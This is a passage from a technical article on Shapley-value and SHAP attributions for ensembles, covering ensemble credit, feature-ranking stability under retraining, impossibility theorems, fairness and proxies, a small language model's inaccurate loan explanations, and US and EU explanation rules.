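|---|---|---|---|
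| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 2.81 | 0.71 |
| Karlen-pypm | 41.2 | 3.11 | 0.92 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 45.8 | 1.06 | −0.21 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 51.7 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| PSI-DRAFT | 71.7 | −1.94 | −1.00 |

More accurate models generally got more credit, but USC-SI_kJalpha got more than MOBS-GLEAM_COVID despite having a larger error. Three of the ten models, including MOBS-GLEAM_COVID, had positive credit over all sub-ensembles but a negative leave-one-out score. They improved small ensembles on average but made the full ensemble slightly worse. The treatment of missing forecasts also mattered, since leaving them out of the scoring makes Karlen-pypm the most accurate model.

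An inaccurate model can be valuable to an ensemble, as a forecast of deaths in Massachusetts for the week ending 25 December 2021 shows. CovidAnalytics-DELPHI was the least accurate of nine models, with an error of 123.4 against 20.4 for Karlen-pypm, yet it had the highest leave-one-out score. It was the only model that predicted too many deaths, so it offset the others' errors.

A small example shows the same pattern. Suppose the true number is 100 and three models predict 90, 92 and 120. The first two average 91, which gives a squared error of 81. Adding the third brings the average to 100.7 and the squared error down to 0.4. The worst forecast, 120, therefore has a leave-one-out score of about 81, compared with about 36 and 25 for the other two.

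### Using the scores

A model's credit depends on the other models in the ensemble, so it doesn't carry over to a different ensemble. If a fourth model joins the example and predicts 118, the average becomes 105 and the squared error is 25. Without the forecast of 120, the average would be 100 and the error would be zero. The leave-one-out score of that forecast therefore falls from about 81 to −25, although the forecast hasn't changed.

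This also limits how useful the scores are for pruning. When three classifiers are all correct, each has a Shapley value of ⅓, even though removing any one of them wouldn't make the ensemble worse. The leave-one-out score of 0 for each classifier reflects this, but not the fact that removing all three would leave no ensemble. A ranking can suggest which models to drop, but it needs to be recalculated after each removal, and the final ensemble needs to be tested on data not used to select the models.

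Drungilas, Vaičiukynas and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley Values as a Strategy for Ensemble Weights Estimation*, used each model's Shapley value as its weight in the ensemble. They scored each coalition of models by the reciprocal of its log loss and treated the empty ensemble as predicting 0.5 for every case. One version of their method dropped any model with a negative value. Changing the empty ensemble's score shifts every model's value by the same amount, so it can't change the ranking, but it can change which models have negative values and are dropped.

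They tested this on two banking datasets, training each base learner on a separate part of the data and repeating the test 100 times. Among ensembles built from one type of model, the version that dropped models ranked first or second. The gains were sometimes very small. With logistic regression on a credit dataset of a million rows, all the weighting schemes performed similarly, and a single model trained on all the data did better than any of them. No base learner on that dataset had a negative value, so none were dropped.

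Rozemberczki and Sarkar suggest paying the owners of models according to their Shapley values. An owner could earn more in such a market by submitting copies of a model. If three owners each supply one classifier and all three are correct, each owner gets a third of the credit. An owner who submitted a second copy of the same classifier would get two of four equal shares, or half of the credit, without making the ensemble more accurate.

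## Ranking features over a whole dataset, and how stable the ranking is

SHAP values explain single predictions, but people often use them to rank features for a model as a whole. The usual score is the mean absolute attribution. For feature j and n rows, it is

Iⱼ = (1/n) × Σ |φⱼ(x)|

where the sum runs over the rows x. Bar charts of SHAP "feature importance" normally show this score.

Taking absolute values before averaging stops positive and negative attributions from cancelling. With background SHAP, if the explained rows are also the background rows, every feature's signed attributions average to exactly zero, because swapping an explained row with a background row only reverses the signs.

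The score doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect or how the effect varies between people. A feature with an attribution of 0.02 for everyone gets the same score as one with an attribution of 2 for one person in 100 and zero for the rest. If the attributions are in log-odds, 2 multiplies the odds by about seven, so the second feature could matter a great deal to a few people. Lundberg and colleagues found rare risk factors with large effects in their model of US mortality. Such features can rank near the bottom of a bar chart of averages, but they are visible in a plot of every row's attribution.

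### Moving predictions without improving them

The mean absolute attribution doesn't use the true outcomes, so a feature can score highly even if it makes predictions worse. Suppose the outcome equals feature A, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature B is also +1 or −1 but is unrelated to A or the outcome. A model that has fitted some noise outputs A + 0.5 × B.

| Features present | Output | Average squared error |
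|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| A only | A | 0 |
| B only | 0.5 × B | 1.25 |
| Both | A + 0.5 × B | 0.25 |

The mean absolute attributions are 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so by this measure B is half as important as A. Adding A lowers the error by 1 and adding B raises it by 0.25, regardless of the order in which they are added, so the model would be better without B. Only attributing the error, or loss, to the features shows this.

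Chen and colleagues used loss attributions to look for a data error they had planted. They trained a boosted model to predict deaths using US health survey data from 1999 to 2008, then tested it on data from 2009 to 2014. In the last four years of the test data, they changed body weight from kilograms to pounds, so the model treated a 70-kilogram person as weighing 154 kilograms.

The ordinary attributions for weight shifted in those years but kept the same general shape as in the training data. Chen and colleagues noted that the error might be hard to spot without colouring the points by survey year. The loss attributions revealed it among people who died. The model treated higher weight as protective, so the false weights lowered these people's predicted risk and made their predictions worse. Among survivors, the same error made the predictions more accurate, and the loss attributions didn't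 clearly reveal it. Averaging loss attributions over everyone could therefore hide the problem, so it is safer to average them separately for each outcome.

They also found a change they had not planted. Blood lead increased the loss much more in the later survey years than in the training data. This may reflect a real change over time, but models also tend to make larger errors on rows they weren't trained on. Comparing the later years with held-out rows from 1999 to 2008 would separate the two explanations.

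### Dividing R² among the features

R² is a common measure of accuracy for regression. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error from always predicting the average. In the example above, R² is 0.75, and its Shapley values are 1 for A and −0.25 for B.

A method called Q-SHAP divides R² in this way for tree ensembles. Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *qshap*, describe software for R and Python that applies it to XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost models. If y is the true outcome and m is the prediction for a coalition, the squared error is

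(y − m)² = y² − 2ym + m²

The first term is the same for every coalition, so it doesn't affect the attributions. The second term's attributions are the ordinary SHAP values multiplied by −2y. The third requires Shapley values for the squared prediction. A tree's prediction is a sum over its leaves, so its square is a sum over pairs of leaves, and the time per row grows with L²D² for a tree with L leaves and depth D. CatBoost's default trees use the same test at every node of a given depth, and a version specialized for these trees was 27 to 591 times as fast in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

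In the main Q-SHAP example, an XGBoost model with 50 trees of depth two predicts California house prices with an R² of 0.765. Median income contributes 0.466 of that, ocean proximity 0.115, longitude 0.067 and latitude 0.059, while the total number of rooms contributes only 0.002. These values are calculated on the training data, so a feature can gain credit by helping the model fit noise. Q-SHAP also uses path-dependent SHAP, so the order of the splits can affect the results.

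The order of the trees can also affect the ranking. Jiang and colleagues avoid comparing every pair of trees by taking each tree in turn and dividing the fall in error it produces among the features, given the errors left by all the trees before it. Suppose features A and B always equal the outcome, which is either +1 or −1. The first tree outputs 0.5 × A and the second 0.5 × B. A and B have identical roles in the finished model, and removing either one leaves the same error. But the first tree reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.25 and the second from 0.25 to 0, so Jiang and colleagues' formula gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. Shapley values for the whole model's R² would give each 0.5.

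### First-mover bias

A ranking can describe one model correctly and still change when someone retrains the model. Suppose a dataset includes both income and salary, which carry nearly the same information. Either would work for the first split, so small random differences in sampling determine which one the algorithm picks.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that this accident can compound in boosting. If the first tree splits on income, it removes part of the signal that income and salary share, so both become less useful to the next tree. They propose that income keeps a slight advantage because the remaining errors partly reflect how the first tree used it. Over hundreds of trees, income would then accumulate most of the credit. With another random seed, salary might do so instead, and the predictions would hardly change.

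Caraker and colleagues' worked example doesn't establish first-mover bias. The outcome is A plus noise, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with A. After a first step that uses A, the potential gain from using A again is 1.23 times the gain from using B. But the ratio was already 1.23 before that step, because A is the true cause. If both features matter equally, simple linear boosting does the opposite of what the theory predicts. After using A, it picks B next, because B has more left to contribute. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this alternation and suggest that thresholds, deeper splits and random subsets of features break it in real trees, so the case for first-mover bias depends on experiments.

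In the most direct experiment, Caraker and colleagues used a group of five equally important features with correlations of 0.9. As they added trees to a single boosted model, the top feature's share of the group's importance grew steadily. When they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the SHAP values, the share stayed flat.

Caraker and colleagues ran a larger experiment 50 times, with new data each time, to measure how well the rankings agreed. Each dataset had 5,000 rows and 50 features, in ten groups of five correlated features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise. They measured agreement as the average rank correlation between runs, where 1 means an identical order.

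| What they explained | No correlation | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| Average over 30 seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

DASH, their own method, trains 200 models with random settings, keeps the accurate ones, selects a varied subset of those and averages their SHAP values.

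As correlation rose, the rankings from single models became less stable but those from the averages did not, which fits the theory. However, the largest model had the least stable ranking even with no correlation, and it predicted less accurately than the other methods. Some of its instability must therefore have another cause. Averaging many independent models also reduces random variation of any kind, so its success is weak evidence of where the variation came from.

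The differences were much larger on some real data. For a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, many of them nearly redundant measurements of tumour size, the rank correlation was 0.376 for the best tuned model, 0.862 for the average over seeds and 0.925 for DASH. For California house prices, with only eight features, the correlations were 0.969, 0.977 and 0.978, so averaging made little difference.

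Averaging over models doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the data. In another test, Caraker and colleagues crossed seven datasets with seven model seeds. Model choice accounted for 41% of the variation in importance scores for the best tuned model and 16% for DASH. With DASH, 74% came from the data, and retraining on the same rows can't reveal that part.

### Random forests

The trees in a random forest train independently, so one tree's choice of feature can't influence another's. The theory therefore predicts that a large forest will divide credit fairly evenly among interchangeable features.

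The results mostly agree. Forests scored 0.978 in the simulation with correlations of 0.9, about the same as DASH, and 0.922 on the breast cancer data. On the California data they scored 0.998, higher than either kind of average. But in the simulation, the forests' five most important features overlapped much less between runs (0.375, against 0.863 for DASH). A rank correlation over 50 features can be high even when the top few, which are the ones most people read, keep changing.

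The forests were also less accurate than DASH's models in that simulation, with a typical error of 0.957 compared with 0.591. Switching from boosting to a forest just to stabilise the ranking could mean explaining a worse model.

### The impossibility theorem

In a companion paper, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can have all three of these properties when equally good models disagree about correlated features:

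- **Faithful:** if one feature has a higher score than another in a model, the ranking places it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training process could produce.
- **Complete:** for any two features, the ranking places one above the other, with no ties.

The theorem requires only that one possible model scores the first feature of a correlated pair higher and another possible model scores the second higher. Suppose two equally accurate models have these mean absolute attributions:

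| | Income | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The proof then has three steps:

1. A complete ranking must place one feature higher. Suppose it is income.
2. A stable ranking must keep that order for model 2.
3. A ranking that is faithful to model 2 must place salary higher, which is a contradiction.

Starting with salary leads to the same contradiction with model 1. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

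The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from its condition: if two models order a pair of features differently, one ranking can't match both. The proof doesn't use correlation, which is only a reason to expect such disagreements. A single unusual model is enough to satisfy the condition, so the theorem doesn't show how often rankings change in practice.

### How often rankings change

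Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. For pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5, they compared mean absolute attributions on a fixed set of rows. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for any such pair, the two features ranked in the opposite order from the majority in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

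One unstable pair is a weak criterion, especially since both features could be near the bottom of the ranking. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models will miss many pairs whose true reversal rate is close to 10%. But the survey's method can also wrongly count stable pairs as unstable. A pair with a true reversal rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, so with 50 independent such pairs, there is a 98% chance that at least one crosses it. This could explain part of the high rate in datasets with many features. The survey also included only correlated pairs, so it can't show how much of the instability came from correlation.

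Correlated features often keep the same order, because an unstable order requires similar importance as well as correlation. In data on 32,581 loans from LendingClub, applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important. None of the correlated pairs in that data was unstable. In the breast cancer data, two measurements of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and models disagreed on their order in 48% of comparisons. For another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, models disagreed in only 2%.

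It also needs some randomness in training. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and features, XGBoost produced the same ranking with all 50 seeds. XGBoost doesn't sample by default, so changing only the seed, as the paper's sample code does, produces identical models and makes the ranking falsely appear perfectly stable. Training on different subsets of the rows, with a fixed seed and no other sampling, still left 45 of the 435 feature pairs unstable in the breast cancer data.

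The choice of rows to explain can add to the apparent instability. Of the 435 pairs, 162 were unstable when the test set changed with each seed, compared with 102 when the test set was fixed.

Caraker and colleagues also derived a formula for the size of the first-mover effect, but it matches measurements poorly. It predicts that boosted trees use the first-chosen feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the others in its group, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3, but the measured ratio for trees of depth six was 1.9. At 0.3, the predicted ratio is 1.1 and the measured ratio was 1.65. In these trees, the imbalance depended much less on correlation than the formula predicts. The impossibility theorem doesn't rely on this formula.

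Instability can still have serious consequences for individuals. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and compared the main reason for each refusal across the models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on the model.

### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy is to give up completeness and allow ties. Averaging the scores from the two models above gives (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 for income and (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3 for salary. The tie is correct because the data and the training method don't favour either feature.

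However, the average doesn't describe either model. If a bank deploys model 1, income is five times as important as salary in that model's decisions. An applicant who asks why they were refused needs model 1's own attributions, and so does a developer looking for the cause of a bad prediction. The average is more useful for finding out which features models trained on this data tend to rely on.

The bank could remove this mismatch by deploying the average of the two models' predictions. Because Shapley values are linear, averaging the two models' signed attributions would then give the deployed model's exact attributions, on the scale the bank uses to average the predictions. Each row's attributions must be averaged across the models before taking absolute values, as DASH does. The theorem paper and the R package shapley take absolute values first, so opposite effects in different models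 don't cancel. The resulting average shows how strongly individual models use each feature, but it doesn't explain their combined prediction.

Averaging can also assign importance to a feature that doesn't affect the outcome but is correlated with one that does. In a simulation where A caused the outcome and B only had a correlation of 0.9 with A, B received 6.8% of the importance in the best tuned model, 7.4% in the average over seeds and 8.9% in DASH. When the correlation was 0.95, B received 17.3% in DASH. This is probably because DASH lets each tree use at most half of the features, so some trees have to use B without A.

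Real averages rarely tie exactly, so someone has to decide whether a gap is large enough to report. Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap between two features by its standard error:

Z = |average gap| / (standard deviation of the gap / √M)

where M is the number of models. Suppose the average gap over 25 models is 0.02 and its standard deviation is 0.20. The standard error is 0.04 and Z is 0.5, so the data don't support an order. They treat a Z of at least 1.96 as evidence of a stable order, but this is too generous if the question is what one retrained model would show. With 25 models, a Z of 2 means that the average gap is only 0.4 standard deviations. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about a third of individual models would still reverse the order.

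The number of models needed for a stable ranking depends on how close the features are in importance. Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25, but for the closest pair in the breast cancer data, averages of 25 models still disagreed about the order 30% of the time. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but the experiment had only 50, so every average probably used the same ones. Their own formula gives about 120 models for this pair.

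### A procedure for reporting a ranking

Someone who plans to publish or act on a ranking can test it in the following way:

1. Fix the rows to explain and the background data, so that differences between rankings come only from the models.
2. Retrain the model at least 20 times with different seeds, using random sampling of rows or features. If the production settings have no sampling, train on different random subsets of the rows instead.
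3. Discard any model that is clearly less accurate than the deployed one on held-out data.
4. Report each feature's average score and its range across the models, alongside its score in the deployed model.
5. For each pair of important features, count how many models reverse the usual order.
6. Group correlated features whose order often changes, and report the group's total.

Correlation alone isn't a good reason to group features, since some correlated pairs, such as age and credit history in the LendingClub data, can be ranked reliably. A group's score should come from adding its members' signed attributions within each row, taking the absolute value, and averaging over the rows. If income gets +0.3 and salary gets −0.1 for an applicant, the group gets +0.2 in that row.

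In the two-model example, if income and salary always push a prediction in the same direction, the group's score is 0.6 in both models, even though their individual scores swap. A report on 20 retrained models might read: "Income and salary together have a mean absolute attribution of 0.6. Income ranked higher in 11 models and salary in 9, so their individual ranks are not reliable."

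## What the attributions do and do not establish

A correctly calculated attribution gives a feature's average contribution to one model's output, under one way of handling absent features. It does not establish what people usually want to know, such as what an applicant should change or whether a lender discriminates.

### Evidence from benchmarks and people

Lundberg and colleagues compared TreeExplainer, their software for explaining tree models, with seven other ways of explaining predictions. They used 21 measures, three types of model and three datasets, one from real kidney patients and two synthetic. TreeExplainer performed best overall on each dataset.

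Three of the measures were the time to explain 1,000 predictions, how closely the attributions added up to the output, and whether the method guarantees consistency. The other 18 hid some features and recorded what happened to the model. They covered every combination of these choices:

- **Which features to hide:** the top-ranked ones, or all the others.
- **How to rank them:** by positive, negative or absolute attribution.
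- **What to put in their place:** the feature's average, values from random training rows, or values estimated from the remaining features.

One test kept the features with the highest positive attributions and set the rest to their averages. A good ranking should keep the output high with only a few features. Tests of absolute attributions measured the model's accuracy instead of its output.

The designers of the method also chose the measures, and some of them favour it. Exact Shapley values add up correctly and satisfy consistency by definition, so no method can score higher on those two measures. Tests that fill gaps from random training rows also treat absent features the same way background SHAP does. The 18 tests are still useful evidence, because another method could have scored higher on them. But they use only the order and sign of the attributions, so they can't show whether an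 attribution of 0.30 should have been 0.20. The published chart also rescales each measure so that the worst and best methods are at opposite ends, which can make a small gap look large.

The same paper reports a study of 33 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They saw four small trees that calculated a "sickness score" from fever and cough. A third symptom, headache, never affected the score. Fever and cough each added 2 points, and three of the trees also added 6 points for certain combinations, such as having both. Participants divided the score among the symptoms for three patients per tree, which gave 12 scenarios. The Shapley-based methods matched the participants' consensus in all 12, while Saabas's path method differed in several.

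This shows that people find the Shapley division natural when a model has two features and they can see all of it. The participants did not have to use the attributions to predict anything. In the tree that rewards the combination, a patient with fever and cough scores 10. Compared with a patient without symptoms, each symptom gets an attribution of 5, but if the fever goes away, the score falls by 8, to 2.

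### Which change would help

A refused applicant may read a negative attribution as advice. Suppose a lender's model approves people who meet both conditions A and B. The lender compares an applicant who meets neither, at (0,0), with an approved applicant who meets both, at (1,1). A second lender approves anyone who meets A or B.

| Features set to the applicant's values | Output, "A and B" | Output, "A or B" |
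|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| **A gets** | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **B gets** | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first lender would still refuse the applicant if they met one more condition, while the second would approve them if they met either. The attributions are identical for both lenders, so they cannot show whether meeting one more condition would be enough.

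SHAP's defenders can reply that it was never meant to advise applicants on how to change a decision. It divides the difference between two cases among the inputs, whereas a remedy depends on how the model's output changes when a few of the applicant's inputs are changed. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, likewise distinguish explanations of which inputs most influenced a decision from explanations of how the decision could have changed.

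Interaction values do distinguish the two lenders, because the joint term is +1 for "A and B" and −1 for "A or B". Running the model on the changed application is simpler. A tree ensemble's output can change only when a feature crosses one of the thresholds in the trees, so one run for each interval between thresholds gives the exact effect of changing a single numerical feature. Testing combinations of changes takes more runs, and the search should leave out changes the applicant can't make, such as becoming younger.

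### Credit for features that could not change the prediction

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) make a more basic objection in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, where they construct models in which SHAP assigns nonzero attributions only to irrelevant features. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Every other feature is irrelevant, and changing it is never necessary to change the prediction.

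Their smallest example has two yes/no features:

| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| X₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the row (1,1), the output is 1. The value of X₁ guarantees this by itself, so X₁ is relevant and X₂ is irrelevant. If all four rows are equally common, the coalitions have these values:

| Neither | X₁ only | X₂ only | Both | X₁ gets | X₂ gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
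| 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

X₁ adds 0.25 if it joins first and subtracts 0.25 if it joins second, so its attribution is zero. X₂ adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its attribution is 0.25. Because the features are independent, background and conditional SHAP give the same values, and the choice between them can't explain X₁'s zero. Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples with continuous outputs and call for reassessing the main conclusions of publications that relied on SHAP.

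SHAP measures how much a feature changes the model's output on average, not whether the feature is necessary. X₂ affects the output when X₁ is 0, and the average includes those cases. X₁'s attribution of zero is also correct, because two opposite changes cancel in the average.

This reply justifies the arithmetic but not the way people have described it. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes earlier work claiming that any feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. This is guaranteed only for a feature that never changes the value of any coalition. X₂ can't change the output for the row in question, yet its attribution isn't zero. An attribution of zero also doesn't mean that a feature has no influence, since X₁ has an attribution of zero but does influence the output.

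Létoffé and colleagues propose a different value function, which equals 1 if the present features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, X₁ gets 1 and X₂ gets 0. This resolves the question about necessity but discards the size of each effect. It doesn't solve the remedy problem either, since A and B each get 0.5 for both lenders.

They also compared the rankings from their software, nuSHAP, with those from SHAP, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that emphasises the top few features. For three boosted models, the average overlap was between 0.05 and 0.17, or between 0.08 and 0.43 when they ranked SHAP values by absolute value. They describe the results as showing essentially no correlation, but the overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on a dataset of iris flowers. We would expect low overlap between scores that measure different things, so it can't show which ranking is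 better.

### The impossibility theorems

The two lenders are a simple case of a general result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who sees only the attributions for a case and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near that case, such as whether the predicted risk rises or falls as income increases.

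Suppose a "rising" model and a "falling" model give the same attributions. Someone judging from the attributions alone must then answer "rising" with the same probability p for both, and will be right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second. These probabilities add up to 1, the same total as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such pairs exist for any two local behaviours.

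A feature's SHAP value does not establish how the prediction would change if the feature changed. Suppose a model uses only income, predicts a 12% risk for an applicant who earns $50,000, and predicts 5% on average. Efficiency requires the SHAP values to sum to the difference between the prediction and the average, so income gets all seven percentage points. The predicted risk at $51,000 could still be 11% or 13%, because a small change to the predictions at other incomes can keep the average at 5%.

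The theorem has these conditions:

- The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average over the background data.
- If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- Some background data lies outside the range of changes in question.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with many kinds of behaviour elsewhere.

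SHAP satisfies the first two conditions. Linear models fail the last one, flexibility, and their attributions do reveal the direction of each effect. Bilodeau and colleagues define flexibility using functions made of straight-line pieces, which suits neural networks. Ordinary trees produce step functions, so they don't fit this definition exactly, but trees with only two levels can represent both lenders.

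Because training may rarely produce such worst-case pairs, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance, over random polynomial models and on eight standard datasets, and found that the methods could fail there too. How often they fail for a particular tree ensemble is an empirical question. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and recommends giving attributions to groups of features instead.

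Researchers do make these false inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. But two opposite effects could have cancelled out, as they did for X₁. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then querying the model directly as often as the question requires.

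### Causes in the model and in the world

Janzing and colleagues argue for background SHAP by giving attributions a causal meaning, but that meaning applies only to the model's inputs. A change in someone's life often alters several inputs.

The loan data that Pratama and Tseng used has one column for income and another for the loan as a share of income. Suppose an applicant earns $40,000 and asks for $10,000, a share of 0.25. If the applicant's pay rose to $50,000, the share would fall to 0.20. Changing only the income column would wrongly leave it at 0.25, so to find out how the model would respond to the rise, one has to update both columns and run the model again.

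Rerunning the model with a changed feature value shows only how the prediction changes. A hospital's model might assign a higher risk to patients who take a certain drug because sicker patients take it. Stopping the drug would then lower the predicted risk but could make the patient worse.

Sarpong and Commey list causal claims from published applied papers. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. This is wrong even as a description of the model, because the attribution covers the feature's whole difference from the reference. If income is $20,000 above average and has an attribution of 0.30, that number does not give the effect of one more dollar.

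Attributions can also mislead about the world when the model fits it badly. Lundberg and colleagues simulated health outcomes that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship less linear, a linear model put increasing weight on features that played no part in generating the outcomes, even when its accuracy still matched that of boosted trees. This is a good reason to explain a model that fits well, but a good fit doesn't show that the correlations the model has learned are causal.

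### Proxies and fairness

An attribution of zero for a protected attribute, such as race, is weak evidence of fairness. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants, 50 from each of two groups, and 40 people in group 1 live in the north of the city, compared with 10 in group 0. A model that ignores the group but refuses everyone from the north would refuse 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
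|---|---|---|
| Live in the north | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Refusal rate | 20% | 80% |
| Background attribution for group | 0 | 0 |

Background SHAP correctly gives all the credit to the neighbourhood, yet the model refuses group 1 four times as often. Conditional SHAP would give the group some of the credit, but it can't show whether the model uses the group directly. Neither method can show whether the lender has a legitimate reason to use the neighbourhood.

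In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that no method applied after training can certify that a model's reasoning is fair without causal assumptions. Attributions can still help find problems, which is easier than certifying fairness. In their example, two applicants differ only in their group and both get loans, but the model penalises one more for debt. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this, but comparing attributions between the groups could. An auditor with full access to a tree ensemble can also search the trees for splits on the protected attribute. The audit should still compare refusal and error rates between groups.

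An ordinary feature can also get a low attribution because a proxy carries some of its information. In Pratama and Tseng's stack, past default ranked 16th of 17 features, although it was one of the strongest predictors in their logistic regression. They explain the low rank by the lender's loan grade, which ranked second and already reflects credit history. A list of reasons for refusal drawn from the stack's attributions would probably omit a past default, even if it had lowered the grade that led to the refusal.

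### When a language model writes the explanation

Pratama and Tseng also tested the common proposal of having a language model turn attributions into sentences. They used phi-2, a small model that Microsoft released in 2023. They prompted it with the applicant's details, the predicted risk and the four largest attributions with their signs, and asked for a clear, professional explanation of two or three sentences, without jargon.

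They audited one case in detail. A 34-year-old renter who earned $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the stack predicted a 94% risk of default.

| Factor | Attribution | In the written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Missing |
| Venture purpose | −0.072 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 | Raises risk |

The text reversed the sign of three of the four factors it named and omitted the one that mattered most. Age wasn't among the four attributions in the prompt. The writing was fluent, so a loan officer could easily have accepted it.

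Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that a single case can't establish a failure rate. Phi-2 is also far weaker than current models. The attributions in the prompt blended SHAP and LIME, so the audit tested whether the text matched that blend rather than SHAP alone. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them quite differently.

Pratama and Tseng partly blame unstable signs in the attributions. Across 100 applicants, income's attribution had its more common sign only 53% of the time, which they compare to a coin flip. But a split near 50% isn't evidence of instability. It would be normal even in a model where higher income always lowers risk, because applicants who earn more than the reference group would get negative attributions and those who earn less would get positive ones.

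Their proposed safeguard is sensible whatever the cause. Software can check that every factor in the text was in the prompt, that each factor's stated direction matches the sign of its attribution, and that the text includes the largest factor. If a check fails, the lender can send a fixed template filled in from the attributions.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal ones. Neither prescribes SHAP or any other method of explaining a model.

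The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) covered the use of the regulation's sample forms. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The circulars were statements of policy about existing law, so withdrawing them did not remove the duty to give reasons.

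Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the duty falls on the organisation that used the system to make the decision, not on the company that built it. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

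It is less clear when applicants can rely on this right. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that an amendment postponed Chapter III's main rules for systems like these to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in that chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

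SHAP can help a lender find the main reasons for a refusal, but a list of scores alone is unlikely to satisfy either law. The applicant needs reasons in words, and "loan grade" may be too vague if a past default lowered the grade. In Pratama and Tseng's data, the four factors in each prompt accounted for 72% of the total attribution on average, so even an accurate short list left out 28%.

### What to report

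Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for anyone who publishes attributions. For a boosted credit model, the entries might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Boosted trees, log-odds of default, single predictions |
| Features and display | 14 columns, with all region columns treated as one feature; signed values |
| Reference | 1,000 random applicants from the training data |
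| Value function | Background SHAP |
| Method of calculation | Exact tree algorithm, all coalitions |
| Properties that hold | Efficiency, symmetry, null player and linearity, for log-odds |
| Approximation and randomness | Exact for these 1,000 rows; spread over ten other samples of 1,000 |
| Sanity check | Attributions change when the model trains on shuffled outcomes |
| Test of accuracy or stability | Change in output after replacing the top five features |
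| Known weaknesses | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Sarpong and Commey's own example for a boosted credit model shows how easily errors occur. It gives the probability of default as the output and calls the calculation exact, but for a typical boosted classifier the exact tree algorithm explains the log-odds. It also reports no sampling error, even though the reference is a sample of 1,000 rows.

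The checklist leaves out three things that matter for ensembles. A report that ranks features should show how the ranking changes when the model is retrained. A report on a stacked model should state whether the attributions cover the whole pipeline or only one base learner. Any report should give the versions of the modelling and explanation software.
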